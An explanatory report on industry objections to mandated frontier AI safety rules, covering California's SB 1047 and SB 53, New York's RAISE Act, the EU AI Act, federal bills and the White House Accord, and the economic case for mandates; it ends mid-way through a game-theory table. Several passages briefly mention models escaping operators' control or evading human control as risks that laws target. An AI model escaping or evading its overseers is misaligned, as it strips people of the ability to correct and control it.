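# Industry objections to mandated AI safety requirements: slower development, lost profits and foreign competition

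## The safety requirements at issue and who objects to them

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written laws and bills to make developers of the most capable AI models guard against severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. Some only require a company to publish a safety plan, while others would let a government block a model's release. AI companies, investors and trade associations have fought many of them, arguing that they slow development, reduce profits and help foreign rivals, especially China, take the lead. Supporters respond that without common rules, competition rewards the least careful companies. Since September 2026, some leading developers have also asked for binding rules.

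A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was in early 2025. Laws usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them, and the most common threshold in American bills is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer is a company that trains frontier models. A mandate is a safety requirement that a law imposes and backs with penalties. California, for example, can fine a large developer that fails to publish a safety plan. A voluntary commitment, such as a company's promise to hire an auditor, carries no fine if the company breaks it.

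Two further terms come from economics. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients are harmed, but the developer is not. In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standard of care because the others do or might, until all of them have less safety than they would have chosen if they had decided together. For example, one developer cuts a month of testing to release first, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up.

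### From a published plan to a limit on pace

The mildest requirement is to publish a safety plan, in which the developer lists the severe harms its models might cause, the tests it runs for them and what it will do if a test goes badly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found this duty in all nine, often with permission to black out trade secrets. A slightly stricter requirement is to tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong. Most of the American bills give the developer 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

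Testing before release means examining each new model for dangerous capabilities. All nine frameworks include some form of risk assessment, but California, New York and the EU let the developer do the assessment itself. Outside audits give part of that work to a third party, and CSIS found that lawmakers disagree about them.

Legal liability makes developers pay for harm their models do to others, on top of any fine for breaking a rule. A government with the power to block releases can do so case by case or by requiring a licence for every frontier model. The most demanding requirement is pacing, its advocates' term for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

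This order is rough, because a broad liability rule could cost a developer far more than a licence that regulators grant quickly. But it shows how widely the instruments vary in strictness, and most of those with legal force are near the mild end. The main ones stood as follows in December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Strongest requirements | Penalty or sanction | Legal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
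| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost; computing providers; auditors | Outside audit, shutdown capability, ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | None: never took effect | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Chiefly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
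| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Published safety plan, incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Law since December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest general-purpose models | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity; the European Commission can order a model's withdrawal | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties apply since August 2025 |
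| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls, outside auditor, board review | None | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan, audit | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | Independent evaluation, power to block | Blocked release | Bill; not passed |
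| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers | Licence before release | Refused licence | Bill; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies, liability, power to block, limits on pace | Blocked release, damages | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

### The state laws

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of the California measures, which differ greatly in how much they demand of developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess each model's risks and put safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audit, according to a California Assembly committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). It would also have set up a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told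 CSIS that even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed a year after vetoing its predecessor, still requires a published plan, incident reports and protection for employees who report dangers. Audits are optional, but a developer must disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. After its final amendments, New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same, but it has a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours for most incidents, and no whistleblower protection. Both laws target catastrophes, defined as harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

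Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires an outside evaluation. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would do the same but was still at an early stage in June 2026. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, follows California's approach.

### The EU's duties

The AI Act works in tiers. Any provider of a general-purpose model above 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Office can also apply them to a smaller model that it judges to pose a systemic risk. The 10²⁵ threshold clearly covers more models than the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws. CSIS reports that Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power went into well-known models, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outsiders' estimates, so the American laws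 may reach more than three models.

The EU's AI Act also covers more kinds of harm. Its definition of a serious incident includes a single death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights. The Act states its duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. The Code calls for outside evaluation, except if a model closely resembles one already known to be safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harms.

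### The White House Accord

The federal government has no comparable law. President Trump's administration relied on voluntary arrangements through 2026. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government access to new models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, has agreements of this kind with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The government has also used its existing powers, issuing an export-control directive on 12 June that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

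The Accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest of the voluntary arrangements. "Super intelligence" in its title is the administration's name for artificial intelligence in general, and Trump has told federal agencies to use the term (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The Accord set out four commitments without dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the dates came on 3 December, after the signers met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

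The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", as the White House put it (quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The Accord asks for an outside auditor, which SB 53 and RAISE do not, but it is not mandatory.

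### The federal bills of 2026

Congress had passed none of its frontier-safety bills by early December 2026. The first substantial text was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Its duties resemble those of SB 53, with much larger fines. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also preempt, or override, state laws on the development of AI models for three years. State rules on how people use AI would remain in force.

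In July the same two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers models above 10²⁶ operations. Developers that have spent the most on AI over the preceding 36 months would face heavier tiers of duties, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, two other members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring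 Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill that would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophe. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had published no text. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

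*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three stronger proposals under consideration by the first week of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.
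- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the administration already does in practice.
- The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

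The SAFE draft is also the first to address pacing directly. CAISI could limit the growth of a company's model capabilities, or the inputs to model development, and require a given level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

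### Who objects and who does not

The industry has no single view of these measures. Trade associations have been the most consistent opponents. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce all lobbied against SB 1047. Industry groups also opposed the milder Great American AI Act, though Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also lists civil society and labor groups among the bill's opponents. Some opponents wanted more regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign for AI safety, opposed the draft because it would have overridden state laws.

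Venture investors entered the dispute early, when Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest technology investors, and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are divided. Meta, which released its Llama models in this form, opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, while the French company Mistral signed it. In December 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke against state-by-state regulation and in favour of a single federal standard. Nvidia and Meta have signed the White House Accord, which contains no legally enforceable commitments.

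The large AI developers have changed their positions the most. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, then opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In December 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Brockman had earlier helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against state AI rules and that Andreessen Horowitz also backs. Google opposed SB 1047 but signed the EU Code. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, supported SB 1047, unlike most of his competitors.

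Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "too blunt" and urged Congress to require disclosure of testing methods. But the company's own model for legislation was one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared.

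In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the office of Whitesides, a sponsor of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By mid-September Senator Schiff (2026) had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Schiff had a bill to promote, however, and a company can call for regulation in general while opposing a particular bill.

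## The case against mandates: delay, cost and ground lost to rivals

The objectors made most of their arguments in 2024, in letters asking California's lawmakers, and later Governor Newsom, to stop SB 1047. The letters address different versions of the bill. When the Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote in March, the bill would have required developers to establish that a model was safe before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other business groups asked for a veto on 6 September, after Senator Wiener had made some concessions. His August amendments replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and removed one planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, as Brice reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (2024).

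Since 2025 the most detailed objections have come from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The bluntest came from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

### Slower releases and uncertain law

The simplest objection is that safety work takes time. Written out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. A mandate makes developers do work before a release, such as tests, paperwork and legal review, that they would not do otherwise. (Factual)
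2. The work delays releases, and doubt about what the law requires delays them further or stops them altogether. (Factual)
3. The work does little to prevent severe harm, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. (Factual)
4. A small gain in safety does not justify the delay. (Value judgment)
5. Lawmakers should therefore not impose the mandate. (Conclusion)

Dan Hendrycks, whose nonprofit Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, said most companies were already testing their models to comply with an executive order from President Biden. The bill, he said, would only turn that into a law that a later president could not rescind. Goldman reported his remarks in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). If Hendrycks was right, the bill would have caused little extra delay. It would also have added little safety at first, becoming useful only if a developer later wanted to stop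 testing. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

To support the second premise, the objectors cited the amount of work the law would require and its wording. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* predicted that developers would spend heavily on following safety guidance from several sources and on fees for the new regulator. The California Chamber of Commerce worried more about the duty to take "reasonable care". A developer can never rule out that a stranger will use its model in a catastrophe, so the Chamber asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable. Daniel Jeffries, who runs the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman that the bill's standards were written "in a frustratingly vague way" and that the rules could change overnight.

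Wiener answered the charge of vagueness in a public letter to a16z and Y Combinator. He wrote that California's attorney general could sue only if a developer had failed to run a safety evaluation or take steps against catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe then occurred. On that reading, the bill's loose wording posed little risk to a careful developer. But Anthropic complained that an earlier version let the attorney general sue for negligence even if no disaster had happened. If Wiener and Anthropic were describing the same text, their disagreement supports the objection that the bill was unclear.

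The Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2024) jointly wrote that SB 1047 assumed there were standards for measuring how likely a frontier model was to cause harm, when there were none. They wanted the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, to develop those standards first. This is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to wait, because without a way to measure a risk, nobody can show that it is small.

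a16z has since added that rules on development age badly. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode from January 2026, three of the firm's staff argued that such rules are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete, since even the definition of AI keeps shifting. Steven Sinofsky, who led product development at Microsoft for years, made a similar case to Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Steven Sinofsky*: governments are rushing to regulate a technology that they do not yet understand, and existing laws may already deal with many of its risks.

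The argument from delay is strongest against rules that require a licence or let officials block a release, because the company has to wait for a decision. It is much weaker against SB 53, which leaves the timing of releases to the company.

### Small firms, investors and open-weight developers

An audit or a safety plan can cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Perault (2025) wrote in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, but startups cannot. Matt Perault is head of AI policy at a16z, which invests in startups and calls them "Little Tech". a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* lists audits, impact assessments and compelled disclosures among the costs that would make it harder for startups to compete with richer rivals. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, makes a similar argument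 in *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, which opposes licensing because it would protect established companies from newcomers.

The 2024 letters also said that investors and founders would go elsewhere. The R Street coalition noted that California depends on capital gains taxes, so losing even a few AI startups to other states could hurt its budget. OpenAI also predicted that companies would leave. Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill covered any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered.

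Wiener also answered the objection about small firms by pointing to the bill's $100 million threshold, since a company that can spend that much on training one model is not small. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that small firms would still be affected, because they build their products on large firms' models. For example, if Meta stopped publishing the weights of its Llama models for fear of lawsuits, a startup whose product runs on Llama would have to find a replacement, even though the bill placed no duty on the startup.

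Open-weight developers had particular reason to worry about liability. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut off the dangerous ones, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. The California Chamber gave the example of an outsider who trains a published model further on data about chemical or biological weapons. Under the Chamber's reading of the bill, the original developer would be held responsible for the result even though it never used that data. The R Street coalition predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, agreed with the bill's aim of making developers accountable, but told Goldman that it did not account for the public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers that also train large models.

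This part of the objection is stronger than the complaint about startups' paperwork because it can apply even if a startup crosses no threshold. But it depends on how far liability extends. According to Wiener, a developer that had tested its model and taken steps against catastrophic risk would have been safe from a suit.

The threshold also had problems. The R Street coalition pointed out that training costs are hard to determine and fall quickly. For example, the law would permanently cover a company that spent $110 million on a model, but not a rival that trained an equally capable one six months later for $90 million. The California Chamber also concluded that dangerous but cheap models would go unregulated. Both criticisms are fair, but they support a better threshold or a broader law, and the objectors wanted neither in California. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Perault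 proposed considering a company's market presence instead of its spending on computing power. SB 53 partly does this with a revenue test that exempts nearly all startups.

Some objectors suspect that the largest developers want rules because rules shut out competitors. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned of an oligopoly if Anthropic and OpenAI got the regulation they were asking for. Trump asked on social media why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, according to *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the large American labs are issuing their warnings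 just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take business from them.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits 2026 better than 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have been odd if they expected the bill to protect them.

### Regulating uses instead of models

a16z's central proposal is that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the building of models alone. Governments have long treated technology in this way, Perault argues. No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the state prosecutes the attacker and does not write rules for hammer factories. In the 1990s American lawmakers put no burdens on the protocols that carry internet traffic, web pages and email, and held developers and users to account for what they did with them.

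The *Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* compares rules on development to a "bank shot" in billiards, which reaches its target indirectly. To prevent fraud, a government can prosecute fraudsters, or it can ask everyone who builds a tool that might help them to assess that risk in writing. a16z thinks prosecution will obviously work better. Existing laws on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust already apply when the offender uses AI, and Perault would spend money on training prosecutors instead of writing new statutes. Trump made a cruder version of the same point in September 2026, when he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

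In the 2024 letters, trade groups argued that SB 1047 required developers to foresee more than they could. CTA and its co-signer said it would be impossible for developers "to anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused", as the bill would have required. The Chamber of Progress objected that the March text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. It also objected that developers had to judge a model before training, when nobody could know what it would be able to do. The California Chamber compared the bill to a law that made the designer of an engine guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around it, and held the designer "automatically liable" if somebody did.

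According to Wiener, the attorney general would have needed to show that the developer had skipped its evaluation or its precautions. That weakens the engine comparison, because the case would be closer to one against an engine maker that never tested its engine. The Chamber of Progress's complaint about timing was stronger, because a test before training can only be a forecast. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a developer to prove a model safe before it exists.

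Regulating uses works well for ordinary crimes. Investigators can usually identify a fraudster, a court can order repayment, and the prospect of prison deters at least some people. Frontier-safety laws mostly address harms for which these remedies may fail. A group that kills thousands of people with an engineered virus cannot compensate them and may not care about prison. If a model escapes its operators' control, there may be no misuser to prosecute. The SAFE AI Act addresses this case by imposing liability for a model's unintended actions. The hammer example also leaves out industries such as aircraft and medicines, where governments do regulate how companies make their products and a failure can kill many people before any court hears of it.

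a16z has itself conceded part of this. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and for the ability to evade human control. It would also let Congress require the makers of the more powerful models to disclose a few facts:

- who built the model, when they released it and what period its training data covers
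- its intended uses and the languages and kinds of input it supports
- its terms of service or licence

The list includes no safety plan, test results or incident reports, so it falls well short of what SB 53 requires. a16z also argues that AI adds no new cybersecurity risk because it strengthens both attackers and defenders. That does not follow, since one side could gain more than the other, and which one does has to be measured.

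### A patchwork of state laws

A company that offers an AI model across the United States has to follow the law of every state where it has customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) feared that SB 1047 would start a "patchwork" of such laws and duplicate federal work. OpenAI asked that Congress set the rules instead. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says that a startup may have to move engineers from its product to compliance each time a state changes its law.

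State laws can also affect people far outside the state. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* warns that one large state, such as California or Texas, could end up setting the rules for the whole country. a16z's *The Evidence Gap* says that a disclosure law in one state might impose duties on a volunteer who publishes open-source code in another, even if the volunteer never meant to offer anything in the first state. American courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden trade between states, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, but a16z acknowledges that they have not settled how the doctrine applies to laws with effects outside a state's borders.

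Wiener replied in 2024 that Congress had failed to act on data privacy and social media and would probably fail on AI too, and that California had repeatedly stepped in to fill the gap. His answer to the threat of companies leaving does not help him against the patchwork objection. If the law applies to any company with customers in California, companies gain nothing by leaving the state, but California is then regulating companies in every other state.

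At the end of 2026, few states had their own safety requirements for frontier developers yet, and one safety plan can meet most of the requirements of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If more states add their own, as Illinois has, the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws will be stronger.

A uniform federal mandate would satisfy this objection, and a16z says it wants Congress to take charge of rules on model development while states police harmful uses. Huang had earlier backed a single federal standard, but on 15 September 2026 he told Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce: "We don’t need any new laws. We don’t need new regulations." Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reports that Dario Amodei had argued for slowing down on the same stage a little earlier.

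### Benefits that arrive later

If better models will cure diseases and raise incomes, each month of delay harms the people who would have benefited. The Chamber of Progress said SB 1047 put at risk progress on Alzheimer's disease, new forms of teaching and cheaper film-making. The R Street coalition mentioned science, medicine and economic growth. To support its letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI would add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy. It also cited a survey in which nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to raise their profits.

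The argument is stronger than a complaint about lost profits. A developer collects only part of the value its models create, and the rest goes to customers, patients and others who pay less than the benefit is worth to them. Because these gains are externalities, a developer deciding how long to test would count its own lost sales but overlook most of what the public loses by waiting, just as it might overlook most of the harm from an accident.

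If a mandate held up all of generative AI by one month, the loss would be a twelfth of McKinsey's yearly total, or about $220 billion to $370 billion. That is a rough ceiling on the cost of a month's delay, since no law under discussion would hold up all of generative AI. If only one new model were delayed, customers would still have the existing models and would lose only the new model's added benefit. That loss may be small for routine office work, but it could be large for a medical discovery that needs the newest model.

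The comparison also depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. In March 2024 the Chamber of Progress dismissed the bill's scenarios as having "no basis in reality", and anyone who believes that will find almost any delay too long. By September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all warning that AI could become too powerful for people to understand and monitor. They may be wrong, but those who oppose delay because of AI's benefits can no longer assume that there is no risk to weigh against them.

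### Rivals abroad

The objection that has most influenced national politicians is that a mandate would hand the lead to China. Its premises are these.

1. Chinese developers are close enough to American ones to overtake them if the Americans slow down. (Factual)
2. A mandate would slow American developers enough for this to happen. (Factual)
3. It would not slow Chinese developers by as much. (Factual)
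4. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting economic and military power, and its systems will set the world's technical standards. (Factual, but a prediction)
5. It would be worse for China to hold this position than for the United States. (Value judgment)
6. That loss would outweigh any harm the mandate prevents. (Value judgment, resting on an estimate of how much harm it prevents)
7. The United States should therefore not impose the mandate. (Conclusion)

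Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American products, objectors have pressed the argument that foreign rivals can catch up. Perault said in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that the release was a reason to reorient American policy, and that if the law regulates how companies develop models, "you’re putting American companies at a disadvantage". In its advice on the national AI action plan, a16z concluded from the release that a country that neglects competitiveness will let others catch up. But DeepSeek released R1 four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and before any state had a frontier-safety law in force. R1 is evidence that Chinese developers can catch up, but it doesn't show whether a mandate would help them.

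On foreign competition, the California Chamber of Commerce wrote in 2024 that the countries which stood to gain "may not play by the same rules". SB 1047 would have applied to foreign companies that served Californians, but a state has little power over a model that anyone can download from abroad. CTA and its co-signer argued that the law could make users less safe, because they would turn to less safe foreign models if American ones became worse or scarcer. The California Chamber similarly predicted that the duty to check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power would drive them to cloud companies outside the United States.

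"Leading" can mean different things in the fourth premise. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, distinguishes between being the first to reach superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan, with evaluators inside companies and checkpoints before each release, threatens both kinds of lead. A company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so a rule that every model must remain withdrawable would in effect forbid open weights.

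The claim about world standards concerns competition in open-weight models. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* argues that whoever supplies the models others build on also shapes the "incentives and norms embedded in the ecosystem", and it puts the share of open-source developers using Chinese tools at 80%. A ministry in another country that builds its services on a Chinese model will probably hire people who know that model and buy more tools that work with it, and switching later will be expensive. Frontier mandates may have little effect on this, because a law that covers only the largest models leaves American companies free to publish smaller ones, which would be enough for many businesses.

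Trump summed up the argument on 14 September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had told journalists much the same in Ireland. His administration sees leadership in AI as central to its competition with China and light regulation as the way to keep it, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Trump also described a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. On the same day, however, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry criticized the calls for a slowdown, as Scribner noted. A public statement is poor evidence of what a government privately wants, but this one does not fit the idea that China hopes America will pause.

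People who accept the fifth premise can still reject the sixth. If a model that nobody can control is dangerous whichever country builds it, building one first is not an advantage. Whether the second premise holds depends on the requirement. A developer that needs two extra weeks to publish a safety plan will not lose a lead of several months, but a law that limits the growth of capabilities for a year might eliminate that lead. Objectors have often used the same words against both kinds of requirement.

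### Openness, speed and the market as safeguards

The last argument is that mandates would make AI less safe, because openness and fast development make it safer. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, a16z and 21 other organizations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. In the copy published by Microsoft, they argue that open weights let many researchers examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. They compare this to open-source software, where transparency has sometimes proved more secure than secrecy. They want protections tied to demonstrable harms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in 2024 that openness lets developers find and patch flaws quickly, and the R Street coalition wrote that open models had been essential to interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

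The signers also had commercial reasons. None of them sells access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

Researchers outside the large companies need models whose internals they can examine, and a law that ended open releases would hurt their work. But open models are only partly comparable to open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a corrected version and most users install it because they want the protection. A person who has downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer one, and can also train the safeguards out of the copy. Publishing the weights therefore helps both people who look for flaws and people who exploit them, and the balance of benefit and harm may differ between a model that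 writes marketing copy and one that can design a pathogen.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047 would hold back technologies that could protect people against dangerous models built elsewhere. CTA and its co-signer expected the bill to restrict red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Neither explained how a bill that required safety testing would restrict red teaming, though companies might do less of it if they feared liability for what the testers found.

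Huang said at Dreamforce that market forces could manage the risks of AI, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*. A bank that loses money to a faulty model will buy its next one from someone else, so developers have good reason to prevent faults that hurt their customers, but less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't customers. Ingham also reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, objected to Anthropic's suggestion that the labs set safety standards jointly. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Altman and Amodei that they could control the pace of AI without a regulatory framework. However, a company that slows its own work may lose customers to rivals that don't.

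## The case for mandates: competition rewards cutting corners

Supporters of mandates agree that a developer can fall behind if it tests for longer than its rivals, so they argue that the law should require the same care of every developer. They add that even a developer with no competitors would test less than the public would want.

### Who gains from a release and who pays for a failure

A developer that releases a model first keeps the extra sales, but most of the harm from a serious failure falls on other people. Suppose that an extra month of testing would cost the developer $100 million and lower the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. On average, the testing would prevent $500 million of harm, five times what it costs. But if the developer would have to pay for only $5 billion of the damage, its expected saving is just $50 million, so skipping the testing is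 more profitable.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gives several reasons why a developer might not have to pay for most of the harm it causes. A disaster could cost more than the company and its insurer can pay. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, spread so widely that nobody can trace them to one company, and future generations cannot sue anyone. The paper compares AI with cars. In 2018 a brake fault led to a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens, and a crash could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. The maker of a crashed car is easy to identify, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used.

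The cost of delayed benefits, which objectors raise, belongs in the same calculation. If the month's delay also cost patients and other users more than $400 million, the testing would no longer be worth doing. More testing is therefore not always better, but the externality argument does show that a developer's profit is a poor guide to how much is enough. For rare but enormous harms, relying on profit probably leads to too little testing.

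### Two developers and a skipped test

Competition adds a separate problem, which a simple game with illustrative figures can show. Developers A and B have finished equally good models, and each must decide whether to spend three months on safety tests. The market is worth $1,000 million. They split it evenly if they release together, but if only one skips the tests, it releases first and takes $800 million. On average, each untested model also costs each company $150 million, because an accident would scare customers away from the whole industry, and costs outsiders $1,000 million.

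| A's choice | B's choice | Profits of A and B with no penalty ($ million) | Profits of A and B with a $250 million penalty for skipping ($ million) | Expected harm to outsiders ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 500 and 500 | 500 and 500 | 0 |
| Skips | Tests | 650 and 50 | 400 and 50 | 1,000 |
| Tests | Skips | 50 and 650 | 50 and 400 | 1,000 |
| Skips | Skips | 200 and 200 | −50 and −50 | 2,000 |

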